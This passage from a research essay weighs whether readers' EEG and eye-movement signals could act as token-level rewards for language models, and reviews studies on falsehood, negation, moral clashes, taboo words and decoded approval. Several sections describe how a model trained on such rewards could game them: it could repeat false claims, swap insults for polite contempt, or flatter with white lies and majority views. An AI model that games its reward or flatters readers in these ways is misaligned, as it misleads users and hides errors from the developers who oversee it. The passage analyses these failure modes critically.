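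Two experiments found an N400 effect for false sentences. The sentences came in pairs such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France", and the researchers measured the response at "France", so the word's length and frequency can't explain the difference. In one experiment, 32 people read word by word. In the other, 49 people read freely while the researchers recorded EEG and eye movements together. When the sentence was false, the free readers also spent longer on the word before leaving it and looked back at earlier words more often. The location of the response is a problem for a word-by-word reward, because if somebody had asked for the capital of France, the wrong word would be "Rome", but the response appears at "France".

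In these sentences, "yellow" is both the true colour and the one Dutch readers expect. *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds* describes an attempt to separate truth from expectation by using openings that suggest no particular next word. The researchers also sorted sentences into true and false by what each participant knew. False words still produced a larger N400. In the P2, a brain response that comes before the N400, senseless words stood out but false ones didn't, so readers may check sense slightly before truth after all.

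### A robin is not a bird

Negation is a better test because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the associations between its other words. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) ran this test in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, asking people to read short sentences and judge each one true or false.

| Sentence | Truth | N400 at the last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
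| A robin is a bird | true | smaller |
| A robin is a tree | false | larger |
| A robin is not a bird | false | smaller |
| A robin is not a tree | true | larger |

The N400 was larger when the two nouns were mismatched, whether or not the sentence was true. A reward that penalised large N400s would therefore score the false "A robin is not a bird" higher than the true "A robin is not a tree". Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand the statement without the "not" and deal with the denial afterwards.

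Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the sentences caused the problem. People normally deny things that somebody might have believed, and nobody believes that a robin is a tree. They wrote 120 sets of sentences in which negation was natural, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and 120 in which it was odd, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". A separate group of people rated both kinds as clearly true (4.5 and 4.8 out of 5), but rated the natural ones 3.9 for naturalness and the odd ones 1.9.

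In the natural sentences, the 24 readers in the analysis showed a larger N400 to false words than to true ones, and "not" did not change the size of the effect. People can evidently take a negation into account within 400 milliseconds. In the odd sentences, the true word "dangerous" produced about as large an N400 as the false word "safe".

That second result matters as much for a reward as the first. A true statement drew the same response as a false one because it wasn't worth making. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers expect a word like "comfortable" or "cheap", which is both true and informative. This fits the view that the N400 reflects what readers expect a writer to say next, which is usually something true if the writer is sensible.

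Later experiments have not settled how often negation works this way. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, weakened the role of association by choosing professions that resemble each other. Their 31 German readers saw sentences such as "George Clooney is a singer" and "George Clooney is not an actor". Without negation, false words produced a response 0.69 microvolts more negative than true words. With negation, true words produced the more negative response, by 0.39 microvolts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. People rated even the true negated sentences as fairly unnatural, at 2.4 out of 4, so the result doesn't contradict Nieuwland and Kuperberg.

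*Informative Use of Negation* is harder to reconcile with their account. Participants had to guess the meanings of made-up words, so "not" was informative, yet it left the N400 unchanged. A later experiment by Nieuwland, which Haase and colleagues describe, used "many" and "few" instead and suggests that the effect depends on how predictable the true word is. When the true word was highly predictable, false words produced the larger N400 after either quantifier. When it was less predictable, the pattern after "few" reversed, as in the robin sentences.

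Language models have had the same weakness. Michaelov and Bergen revisited an experiment with sentences about prosecutors who accuse either defendants or sheriffs in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020). "Defendants" produced a smaller N400 than "sheriffs", and starting the sentence with "few" instead of "most" shrank the difference but didn't reverse it. When they ran the sentences through two recurrent networks, an older type of language model, surprisal also depended mainly on whether the event was typical. Current models handle negation far better, so on sentences like these a policy may already represent the truth more accurately than its reader's N400 does.

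### Reading false history

Eye movements over longer texts give a better idea of what a developer could record from someone reading an answer. In *Differentiating Text-Based and Knowledge-Based Validation Processes during Reading*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2020) had 47 Dutch speakers read 80 short texts about well-known history. Each text had ten sentences, and the eighth was either true or false. One text said either that the Statue of Liberty was delivered from France to the United States or that it was not. Half the true sentences and half the false ones contained "not" or "never", so negation couldn't explain any difference between true and false sentences.

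| | True sentence | False sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-pass reading time | 1,463 ms | 1,635 ms |
| Time spent rereading it | 422 ms | 512 ms |
| Chance of going back to it | 51% | 60% |
| First-pass reading time on the next sentence | 1,923 ms | 2,010 ms |

Falsehood slowed readers on all of these measures. The first reading took about 12 per cent longer, and readers went back more often. But the times for single readings had a standard deviation of about 770 milliseconds, more than four times the effect. If the times followed a normal distribution, a random reading of a false sentence would take longer than a random reading of a true one only about 56 per cent of the time. Some of that spread comes from differences between readers and between sentences, so comparing one person's readings of similar sentences would distinguish false from true more reliably.

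The result in the last row is a problem for credit assignment. The next sentence was always accurate, yet people spent 87 milliseconds longer on it when it followed a false one. Even if a developer divided the reward among sentences instead of words, a true sentence would be penalized for the false one before it.

Context also affected how people read. Before the critical sentence, some texts described how smoothly the project had gone and others described money troubles and delays, but both versions were historically accurate. Readers went back to the true sentence in 54 per cent of cases after reading about the troubles, compared with 48 per cent after the smoother version. They also read the false sentence slightly faster the first time if they had read about the troubles, which prepared them for it. In fiction, context can override ordinary knowledge. After a cartoon-like story about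 an amorous peanut, readers show a smaller N400 when told that the peanut is in love than when told that it is salted.

This matters for fabricated answers because they are usually internally consistent. Suppose a model invents a court case with a judge, a date and a ruling. The name of the case might make a lawyer pause, but each later detail fits what came before, so readers will find it easier to accept.

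Less blatant conflicts have smaller effects on reading times. In *Processing Information During Regressions*, the first fixation on a word averaged 216 milliseconds when the word was implausible and 208 when it was plausible. In *Eye Movements Reveal Delayed Use of Construction-Based Pragmatic Information*, readers spent no longer on "carrots" before first leaving the word when someone chopped them with an axe than when someone used a knife. According to *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, a source's expertise also affects reading times when a sentence conflicts with what people know, but not when it agrees. A reader's trust in a chatbot could therefore change the reward for its mistakes.

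### A reader who expects Sydney

Van Moort and colleagues chose facts that people like their participants knew, and the other experiments relied on similar knowledge, so the results show what happens when a statement conflicts with a correct belief. A mistaken belief should have the same effect, slowing readers at a true claim that contradicts it but not at a false claim that matches it. *More than true or false* reviews evidence that readers unintentionally compare claims with their prior beliefs as well as their knowledge.

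The opening "The capital of Australia is" can be followed by "Sydney" or "Canberra". In this example, the reward is the negative of human surprisal in bits. The probabilities below are invented, and the remaining probability goes to other words, such as "a" or "not".

| | Sydney | Canberra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability for a reader who expects Sydney | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Reward from that reader | −1 | −4 |
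| Probability for a reader who knows the capital | 1/128 | 1/2 |
| Reward from that reader | −7 | −1 |

The reader who expects Sydney gives the false word a reward 3 bits higher than the true one. Cleaner recordings wouldn't fix this, because they would accurately measure a mistaken expectation.

Averaging over many readers helps only if enough of them know the answer. If a share $q$ of readers know the capital, the average advantage of the true word is

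$$6q-3(1-q)=9q-3$$

which is positive only when more than a third of them know it. The threshold is below a half because the informed readers in this example are more confident. If the mistaken readers were the confident ones, it would be above a half. In effect, the reward takes a vote in which confident readers count for more.

Raw reading times could favour "Sydney" even among people who know that "Canberra" is correct. The two extra letters in "Canberra" would add roughly 40 milliseconds, while the informed reader's 6 bits of extra surprisal at "Sydney" would add only 12 to 24. A reader who notices the mistake may reread, though, which would increase total reading time. The N400 avoids the extra-letter problem, but both cities are closely associated with Australia, which should reduce the response to either name.

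### Easy to read, easy to believe

Rewarding easy text could also make false statements more convincing, because fluency, the ease with which people process something, affects whether they judge it to be true. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Many later experiments replicated it, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put its size at between about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

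Knowing the facts gives people only limited protection against believing a repeated falsehood. In 2015 Fazio and colleagues showed that repeating a false statement, such as "a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear", made it more believable even when it contradicted something participants knew.

In 1999 Reber and Schwarz tested fluency without repetition by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. The experiment varied the colour of the print rather than the predictability of the words, so it supports a worry about low-surprisal text only by analogy. Repetition is more relevant, because repeating a claim also makes it more predictable.

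Unkelbach showed in 2007 that people's tendency to judge easily processed statements as true can be reversed. After practice in which the easy statements were mostly false, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. The tendency is therefore probably learned, and it is reasonable as long as true statements are usually easier to process than false ones. A language model rewarded for ease could break that connection between ease and truth while its readers kept relying on it.

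Repeating a word reduces the N400 to it, so a policy penalised for large N400s could lower the penalty on a false claim by repeating the claim. The repetition would also make the claim more believable to readers.

### Mistakes that models make

Researchers have begun to record how readers' brains respond to errors by language models. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, had a small model describe 60 images. From each description they took one accurate sentence and one containing a hallucination, a plausible but incorrect detail such as an object that wasn't in the picture. Twenty-seven people looked at each image for six seconds, read a sentence word by word, and judged whether it matched. They answered correctly 84 per cent of the time.

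The researchers trained classifiers on the EEG to tell hallucinated words from accurate ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated word above a random accurate one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Words compared | Same reader | New reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations people caught, against accurate words | 0.94 | 0.86 |
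| Hallucinations people missed, against accurate words | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hallucinations people caught, against ones they missed | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Each figure is the best of three classifiers. The first row is impressive, but the classifiers used activity across several time windows and frequency bands, so it isn't evidence about the N400 alone. The participants also knew they would have to judge the sentence, and a mismatching word settled the answer. Part of the signal may reflect that decision, which someone casually reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have to make. An experiment by Wiswede and colleagues, which Haase and colleagues review, supports this concern. False sentences produced a late negative shift only in the group that had to judge their truth.

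Zhu and colleagues conclude that EEG reveals hallucinations only when people recognise them, but the last row of the table makes that less certain. If the brain treated missed hallucinations just like accurate words, a classifier should separate missed hallucinations from caught ones about as well as it separates accurate words from caught ones, but it couldn't. A likely reason is that the classifiers had too few examples to learn from, because people missed only about one hallucination in eight, or roughly seven each.

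The averaged brain responses also leave this question open. Caught hallucinations produced a larger N400 than accurate words, but missed ones didn't differ reliably from either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who miss a mistake may still register the conflict unconsciously. There were too few missed words to confirm or rule this out, but the data make a large response to them unlikely.

The effect of grammatical mistakes also depends on whether readers notice them. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, readers rejected only 21.7 per cent of sentences whose verb didn't agree with its subject, and they read much more slowly when they caught the error than when they missed it. Factual errors are easy to miss too. *Validation of illustrated texts* describes a theory in which readers check a statement by rough pattern matching, so words with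 enough features in common pass without closer analysis. That would explain why many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Language models tend to make this kind of mistake, giving a name or date that is wrong but of the right sort.

Eye-tracking studies of news don't settle whether readers' eyes respond to falsehood. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) summarises several in which people made longer fixations, and their pupils widened, when they read fake news. But real and fake stories also tend to differ in wording, which could explain the longer fixations. The paper also describes an experiment in which readers could hardly tell AI-written articles from human ones, while a model trained on their gaze and physiological signals could. Bodily signals can therefore carry information that readers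 can't report, but in this experiment the information concerned who wrote the text, and a difference in style would be enough to produce it.

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers' gaze differed mainly with whether they believed a clip was real, and hardly differed between real and generated clips. Viewers who were fooled had looked more at areas away from the flaw.

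### Would expert readers fix this?

Developers could recruit readers who know the subject, and Zhu and colleagues call for studies with experts in medicine, law and science. In the Australian example, using such readers would be enough to give the true word the higher reward. Expertise would remove the most serious failure, in which a common misconception gets a higher reward than the truth.

Using expert readers wouldn't make the signal strong, though. The readers in the history experiment already knew the facts, as experts would, and a false sentence still slowed their first reading by only 12 per cent. The people judging image descriptions had seen the evidence seconds earlier and still missed some of the mistakes. Experts also have expectations, so a cardiologist may pause longest at a true sentence about a new trial that contradicts the textbooks.

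Gaze predictors make the proposal even harder, because a predictor would have to encode the fact that Australia's capital is Canberra to reproduce an expert's pause at "Sydney". Training on recordings of experts could supply the facts that appear in them, but not the millions of others that a policy might get wrong, and a network of 125 million parameters can't store many of those. A developer who has a model that does encode the facts could use it to check the answer directly, without predicting how long anyone would look at each word.

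Without a predictor, an expert has to read every new answer in person, and one who notices the mistake could simply correct it.

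## Do they register harm?

An answer can be accurate and still insult its reader, push them towards a bad decision or help them hurt someone else. To discourage such answers, a reward would have to detect disapproval as well as disbelief. People's brains respond within half a second to statements that offend their values, but someone with different values responds the same way to the opposite statement.

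### Opposite answers to one survey

*Right or Wrong?* (Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues, 2009) reports EEG recordings from two groups of Dutch men as they filled in an attitude survey. Twenty-one were members of a strict Christian party, which at the time admitted only men. The other 22 weren't religious and voted for parties with opposite positions on moral questions. Both groups read each statement word by word, then rated how much they agreed with it. Ninety of the statements came in two versions that differed by one word, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action". Across the survey, the two sets of words were closely matched in length and frequency.

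The researchers compared words that clashed with a group's values with words that fitted them. They kept only the two-thirds of responses in which a participant strongly held the view typical of his group. Clashing words produced three effects:

| Time after the word appeared | Effect of a clash with the reader's values |
| --- | --- |
| 200 to 250 ms | 0.50 microvolts more positive |
| 375 to 425 ms (N400) | 0.50 microvolts more negative |
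| 500 to 650 ms | 0.46 microvolts more positive |

The last effect is a late positivity, which is usually larger for emotional words and pictures than for neutral ones. Both groups showed all three effects, the Christians in response to "acceptable" and the others in response to "unacceptable". When the same words came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that", neither group showed a difference, so the words alone don't explain the result. The effects shrank to about 0.3 microvolts when the researchers included milder opinions.

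A developer who averages over readers would lose most of this signal. Suppose "acceptable" clashes with the values of a share $q$ of readers and "unacceptable" clashes with everyone else's, and all respond equally strongly. The average difference in late positivity between the two words is then

$$0.46\,q-0.46\,(1-q)=0.46\,(2q-1)$$

microvolts. If 60 per cent object to euthanasia, the difference is 0.09 microvolts, and if the readers are evenly divided, it is zero. Penalising the late positivity would teach a policy to side with the majority or, if it trained on one person's recordings, to agree with that person. Neither is the same as avoiding harm, since a fair answer about euthanasia has to report views that some readers find appalling.

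### Expectation or disapproval?

The N400 in this experiment may reflect values only indirectly, through ordinary surprise at an unexpected word. Kunkel, Filik and colleagues (2018), in *Task-dependent evaluative processing of moral and emotional content during comprehension*, point out that a strict Christian who reads "In a bad marriage, divorce is an" doesn't expect the next word to be "acceptable". On this view, the groups differ because they expect different words.

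Experiments with stories support this view. Kunkel and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Leuthold and colleagues, in which people simply read about everyday wrongs such as cheating on a partner. Immoral acts didn't increase the N400, but they did produce a late positivity from about 320 milliseconds. Kunkel and colleagues then used the same stories with two tasks. When participants judged whether the act was moral, immoral acts produced a larger negative shift at the front of the head. When they judged the emotional content, the late positivity appeared again. The response to the same sentence therefore depends on what the reader is trying to do, which a developer can't control when people read a chatbot's answers for their own purposes.

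Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, separated immorality from implausibility more carefully. They analyzed data from 33 English speakers who read short texts for comprehension. In the first sentence of one set of texts, Rose was late for work, saw school children crossing in front of her, or found that her car had no gas. The second sentence was always "So she sped up the car immediately". The table gives averages over 90 such sets. The ratings came from people other than the 33 readers, and the voltages in the last row are calculated from the differences that Meng and colleagues report.

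| | Neutral (late for work) | Immoral (children crossing) | Implausible (no gas) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral acceptability, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Plausibility, from 1 to 5 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Surprisal under GPT-3 | 6.3 bits | 8.1 bits | 12.0 bits |
| Late positivity, compared with neutral | | +1.3 microvolts | +0.2 microvolts |

This is some of the best evidence for the proposal. The immoral version had much lower surprisal than the implausible one but produced a much larger late positivity. Moral ratings helped predict the size of the late positivity even after accounting for plausibility, but plausibility didn't reliably improve the prediction after accounting for moral ratings. So the late positivity seems to carry information about the described act that surprisal doesn't.

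It is weaker evidence that the signal reflects a particular reader's disapproval. After the recording, participants rated the immoral texts, but their ratings didn't reliably predict the size of their own brain responses (p = 0.14). Texts that people found immoral also tended to be emotional, so either property could have caused the responses. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical errors, irony and switches between languages also produce late positivities. A developer who saw one therefore couldn't tell whether the reader was shocked or had trouble with the grammar.

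Even if the response reflected disapproval, readers would be disapproving of Rose, not the writer of the sentence. A road safety leaflet could describe the same act and produce the same response. A policy penalised for that response would learn to avoid describing wrongdoing, including in history, journalism and advice to victims.

Later work also hasn't consistently reproduced the late response to a clash of values. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports a larger late positivity for morally charged words than for neutral ones, but it was no larger for words that clashed with the moral context than for words that fitted it. This signal could show that a topic is morally sensitive, but not whether the answer handled it well.

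### Taboo and emotional words

Offensive words should be easier to detect than immoral acts because the offence is in the word itself. Such words affect reading times, but not always in the same direction. In *Emotion words affect eye fixations during reading*, people generally spent less time looking at positive and negative words than at neutral ones, though common negative words showed no such advantage. Taboo words tend to slow people down. *Dutch taboo norms* cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise taboo words as words than emotional or neutral ones, even after the researchers controlled for other word properties.

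In the eye-tracking study *Effects of context and individual differences on the processing of taboo words*, readers paid more attention to taboo words than to other words, the University of Illinois reports. They also spent more time on the word and its sentence when a saint swore in a situation where swearing was appropriate. Readers could have slowed down because they didn't expect a saint to swear, even if the word did them no harm.

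EEG separates taboo words from merely unpleasant ones better than reading times do. In *Social acquisition context matters* (Sendek, Herzmann and colleagues, 2021), 23 American students saw single words and decided whether each was a real word. American taboo words produced a larger late positivity than negative words of similar unpleasantness and arousal (how stirred up people say a word makes them feel). More taboo words produced larger responses. Decision times barely differed, at 636 milliseconds for American taboo words and 632 for neutral ones.

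British taboo words produced no larger a late positivity in the students than ordinary words did, although a separate group of Americans had rated them as clearly taboo. Sendek and colleagues conclude that a word acquires its force through social experience, and that knowing it is rude isn't enough. Poorer understanding may also have contributed, because the students recognised only 76 per cent of the British words, compared with 91 per cent of the American ones. The researchers analysed only correct responses, but students could have guessed correctly without knowing what a word meant. In either case, recordings from one country's readers could miss insults that offend people in another.

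Ahmadi Ghomroudi, Scaltritti and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Based Decoding of the Perception and Regulation of Taboo Words*, tested how well a classifier could sort such responses in recordings from 35 Italian speakers. The classifier distinguished taboo from neutral words with 70 per cent accuracy, taboo from negative words with 66 per cent, and negative from neutral words with 54 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent. All the reported hit rates are whole multiples of 1/35, which suggests the classifier sorted each person's average response to about 40 words. A reward for every token would need to work from a single response, which is much noisier.

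The participants rated the taboo words as less unpleasant than the negative ones and about equally arousing, yet the taboo words were easier to tell from neutral words. So neither unpleasantness nor arousal fully explains the response. But arousal contributes to late positivities in general. Kunkel and colleagues note that pleasant pictures and positive words also increase them, so delighted and disgusted readers can produce similar responses. In the multi-laboratory study *Taboo language across the globe*, words that were more arousing and less pleasant were also rated as more taboo and more offensive. Arousal can therefore help identify offensive words, but penalizing it would also penalize good jokes, declarations of love and urgent safety instructions.

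### When a harm becomes visible

How much any such signal can help depends on when the reader could first recognise the harm.

| Where the harm becomes visible | Example | Could a response within a second carry it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a word | An insult | Yes, if the reader knows the word and minds it |
| In a whole passage | Loan advice that mentions only the advantages | Only if the reader notices, and probably at the wrong word |
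| In consequences for the reader | A dose that is dangerous with another medicine | Only if the reader already knows of the danger |
| In consequences for others | Help with breaking into a neighbour's accounts | Only if the reader cares about the victim |

A harm that depends on several sentences can still produce a quick response if one word completes it. "Sped up" is harmless until the reader knows that children are crossing, but the late positivity in that experiment began about 300 milliseconds after the phrase appeared. One-sided advice has no word that completes the harm. If an answer leaves out a loan's exit fee, every sentence in it may be true and well written, and there is no mention of the fee for which to record a reading time. A reader who later senses that something is missing may pause, but the pause will fall on whatever they are reading then.

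Manipulation is even harder to detect, because it usually works best when the reader doesn't notice it. Flattery may even earn a better reward than honesty. In *Tell me sweet little lies*, people read about social situations in which someone told either a white lie or a blunt truth. Blunt truths increased the N400 when people strongly expected a white lie, but white lies didn't increase it. A penalty on large N400s would therefore favour the lie in those situations. A model trained this way might praise a bad business plan because the person who wrote it expects praise.

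When the harm comes later, readers can react to it while reading only if they know enough to foresee it. False claims likewise require relevant knowledge. A pharmacist might react at once to a dangerous dose, but a patient unaware of the danger won't. A developer could instead wait to learn what happened to the patient and use that outcome to score the whole answer. Reading times could at most help divide that score among the tokens.

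When an answer could harm other people, the signal may favour the harmful answer even if the reader understands everything. Someone who asked for help breaking into a neighbour's accounts will be pleased by clear instructions and annoyed by a refusal. The neighbour never reads the answer, so no recording includes their reaction.

### Avoiding the insult or rephrasing it

The proposal is most likely to work for offensive wording, where the harm is in the words themselves and readers respond quickly. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eye movements help to detect hate speech. It used eye-movement recordings from 43 people who had read 90 German sentences about women, some hateful and some neutral or positive. After each sentence, the readers rated how hateful it was and how sure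 they were.

People made more fixations on sentences they found more hateful, but also on sentences they felt less sure about. More fixations could therefore mean that a reader was offended or just undecided. None of the gaze measures predicted how much a person's rating differed from everyone else's.

Alaçam and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to predict individual readers' ratings. They scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful sentences a classifier finds with how often it is right when it flags one. Adding the reader's gaze raised a general-purpose language model's score from 0.57 to 0.63. Training the model on hate speech first, without gaze data, raised it to 0.68, and adding gaze then raised it to 0.69. Text alone therefore provided most of the benefit. The toxicity reward that Wu and colleagues used also didn't require measurements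 from readers.

Suppose, though, that the signal detected offensive words perfectly. A policy could then raise its reward by dropping the contempt or by expressing it politely. To take an invented example, a starting model answers a question about women in engineering with a crude insult 30 per cent of the time, with the same contempt in polite words 30 per cent of the time, and fairly 40 per cent of the time. If the insult costs 3 units of reward more than either of the others and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives these probabilities:

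| | Crude insult | Polite contempt | Fair answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After training | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The insults almost disappear, and contemptuous answers fall from 60 to 44 per cent. But polite contempt becomes more common, and its ratio to fair answers stays at 3 to 4 because both get the same reward. If polite contempt read slightly more smoothly and so earned about 0.3 units more, it would become as common as fair answers. It might also do more damage than the insults, since people more readily believe what is easy to read.

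The German data include the sentence "Women are psychologically not made for complex work", which expresses contempt without using offensive words. Its readers often disagreed about how hateful it was, even when they felt sure of their own ratings. To penalise the sentence reliably, a reward has to respond to its claim, but readers who agree with the claim have no reason to object.

The penalty would also apply to legitimate uses of offensive words, such as explaining what a slur means or quoting a threat in a police report. For known taboo words, a word list would have much the same effect. Recorded responses could be more useful for new or coded insults that no list or classifier includes yet. But a developer would need recordings from the people those insults target, and would have to keep them separate from other readers' recordings. If an insult offends one reader in twenty and the rest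 don't react, the average response is a twentieth of the offended reader's.

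## Do other brain signals carry a judgement that these lack?

A developer can't tell from a long reading time or a large N400 whether the reader objected to the word. Some researchers therefore look for brain activity that follows a judgement, such as the response to seeing a mistake, or train classifiers to recognise approval. The best classifiers so far correctly distinguish answers people strongly like from answers they strongly dislike about four times in five. For single words, classifiers do only a little better than guessing, and some of them measure expectation, sentiment or effort instead of approval.

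### The response to a mistake

When people make a mistake or notice one, their EEG shows a response called the error-related potential. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that software can detect this response after a single event, without averaging over many. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types of error-related potential. The type closest to reading a chatbot's answer occurs when someone watches a system they don't control make a mistake.

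This signal is closer to a judgement than the N400 because it depends on what the person wants to happen. The same cursor movement is right or wrong depending on where the target is. The response shows only that something is wrong, not what would have been right. Rejecting one of two options identifies the other, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so rejecting one gives little information about which it should have chosen.

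### From voltages to a reward

A classifier has to learn what the response looks like in a particular person. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a cursor jump at random between neighbouring points on a grid, with a target in one corner, and silently judge whether each jump was acceptable. The researchers labelled jumps within 45 degrees of the direct line to the target as correct and those more than 90 degrees off it as incorrect, which gave about 86 of each per person.

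They then took the EEG from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each jump and averaged the voltage over steps of 50 milliseconds. The classifier is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$z=w_0+\sum_{e,k}w_{e,k}\,v_{e,k}$$

Here $v_{e,k}$ is the average voltage at electrode $e$ in time step $k$. Calibration finds the weights that best separate the two kinds of jump. The classifier was right on 67 per cent of the jumps held back from calibration for one person and 64 per cent for another. Random guessing would exceed 56 per cent only about one time in twenty.

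To turn such an output into a reward, a developer converts it into the probability $p_t$ that the person saw a mistake at step $t$. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, add this to the reward for the task itself:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\,(0.5-p_t)$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a move that is 90 per cent likely to be a mistake loses 0.12, and one that is 20 per cent likely to be a mistake gains 0.09. In a language model, this formula would encourage padding, because most words are acceptable and each would add a small reward. Replacing 0.5 with the average $p$ for ordinary words would mostly remove that incentive.

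### Robots that learn from error signals

Error signals have helped to train simulated robots. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. When the arm was rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions, it never learned the task. With the error signal added, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time late in training, compared with 54 per cent for a dense reward designed by hand.

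In the experiment by Kim, Shin and Jang, the arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without EEG and 37 per cent with $\alpha=0.3$, but only 14 per cent with $\alpha=0.5$. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The arm also had the fewest collisions at $\alpha=0.5$, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. A language model pushed towards caution in the same way might become vague, since a vague answer gives a reader less to object to.

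In both experiments, the researchers replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot, and nobody watched the arm itself. A replayed response can be informative about the arm's moves only if software matches responses to errors with bad moves, which requires the bad moves to be identified beforehand. The results therefore mainly show how much decoding noise a learning algorithm can tolerate. In their own test, Fidêncio and colleagues simplified further by assuming perfect error detection and giving the algorithm the true labels.

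The signal is still better suited to robot control than to text. A robot's move starts at a known moment, and an observer can see at once whether it goes towards the goal. Readers choose when to look at each word, and they may not realise a statement is wrong until several words later.

Mistakes are also far more common in these experiments than in a good model's answers. Fidêncio and colleagues give 20 to 30 per cent as the usual error rate. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80 per cent of mistakes and 80 per cent of correct events. If a quarter of events are mistakes, 57 per cent of the events it flags really are mistakes, but if one word in a hundred is a mistake, only 4 per cent of the words it flags are.

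### Decoding approval of text and images

Researchers have tried to decode people's reactions to single words, sentences and whole outputs. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports classifiers for single words. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used sentences from film reviews. Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, recorded people reading a language model's answers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded people judging generated images.

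| | What the classifier separates | People | Accuracy | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | True and false final words | 13 | 62% | 50% |
| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | Final words that fit or clash with the reader's moral views | 13 | 52% | 50% |
| Harada and Oseki | The more positive of two sentences, from text and EEG | 12 | 83% | 50% |
| Park and colleagues | Very satisfying and very dissatisfying answers | 30 | 81% | 52% |
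| Zhang and colleagues | Satisfying and unsatisfying images | 10 | 81% | 50% |

The 62 per cent accuracy for false words is the most relevant figure for a reward at every token. Readers saw statements such as "A baby cat is called a puppy" one word at a time, then pressed a button to say whether each was correct. When the researchers removed signals from the eyes and muscles, the 62 per cent fell to 59.

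The response was easy to assign to the right word in this experiment because the false word always came last and stayed on the screen alone for 1.5 seconds. The earlier words each took more than 0.8 seconds, so a 300-word answer would take over four minutes at that pace.

The result for moral statements is more discouraging. The classifier couldn't separate agreement from disagreement, even though the researchers chose participants with similar views on racism, immigration and the rights of women and gay people, and showed them news clips before the statements to strengthen their reactions. It did separate morally charged words from neutral ones 76 per cent of the time, but the charged words always ended the sentence, while the neutral ones were words such as "should" and "about" that came earlier. The words' position, or how much meaning they carried, could explain that success.

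### Surprise and effort in spoken dialogue

Mihić Zidar and colleagues tried the cursor classifier on conversation. An AI agent read sentences aloud to the two participants, and some ended with an odd word, as in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold". The classifier's output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the odd words. The output fluctuated in the same way when the researchers ran the classifier continuously over the cursor recordings it was trained on, so language can't be the only problem. The classifier was trained only on the moments just after a cursor jump, and nothing in that training determined what it should output at other times.

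A working classifier could still have been detecting surprise, even though the researchers call the signal agreement. They chose the expected endings by how often people supply them, and asked participants to rate how expected each ending was. Used as a reward, such a classifier would have favoured "soup" over "mold" even when the soup really was mouldy.

The study also tested a classifier for mental workload on two other people. It was calibrated to distinguish mental arithmetic from rest, and its accuracy was 68 per cent for one person and 81 per cent for the other, where guessing would rarely exceed 54. Both then played a ten-round spelling contest against an AI agent, with words that went from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". Decoded workload rose steadily for one participant. For the other it peaked around the seventh round and then fell, perhaps because the words had become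 so hard that the participant stopped trying.

A workload classifier may transfer from arithmetic to speech, but effort doesn't imply disapproval. People work hard to follow both a muddled explanation and a clear explanation of a difficult subject. A reward for low workload would encourage a model to avoid difficult subjects, much as a reward for fast reading encourages it to avoid long words.

### Training a language model on decoded sentiment

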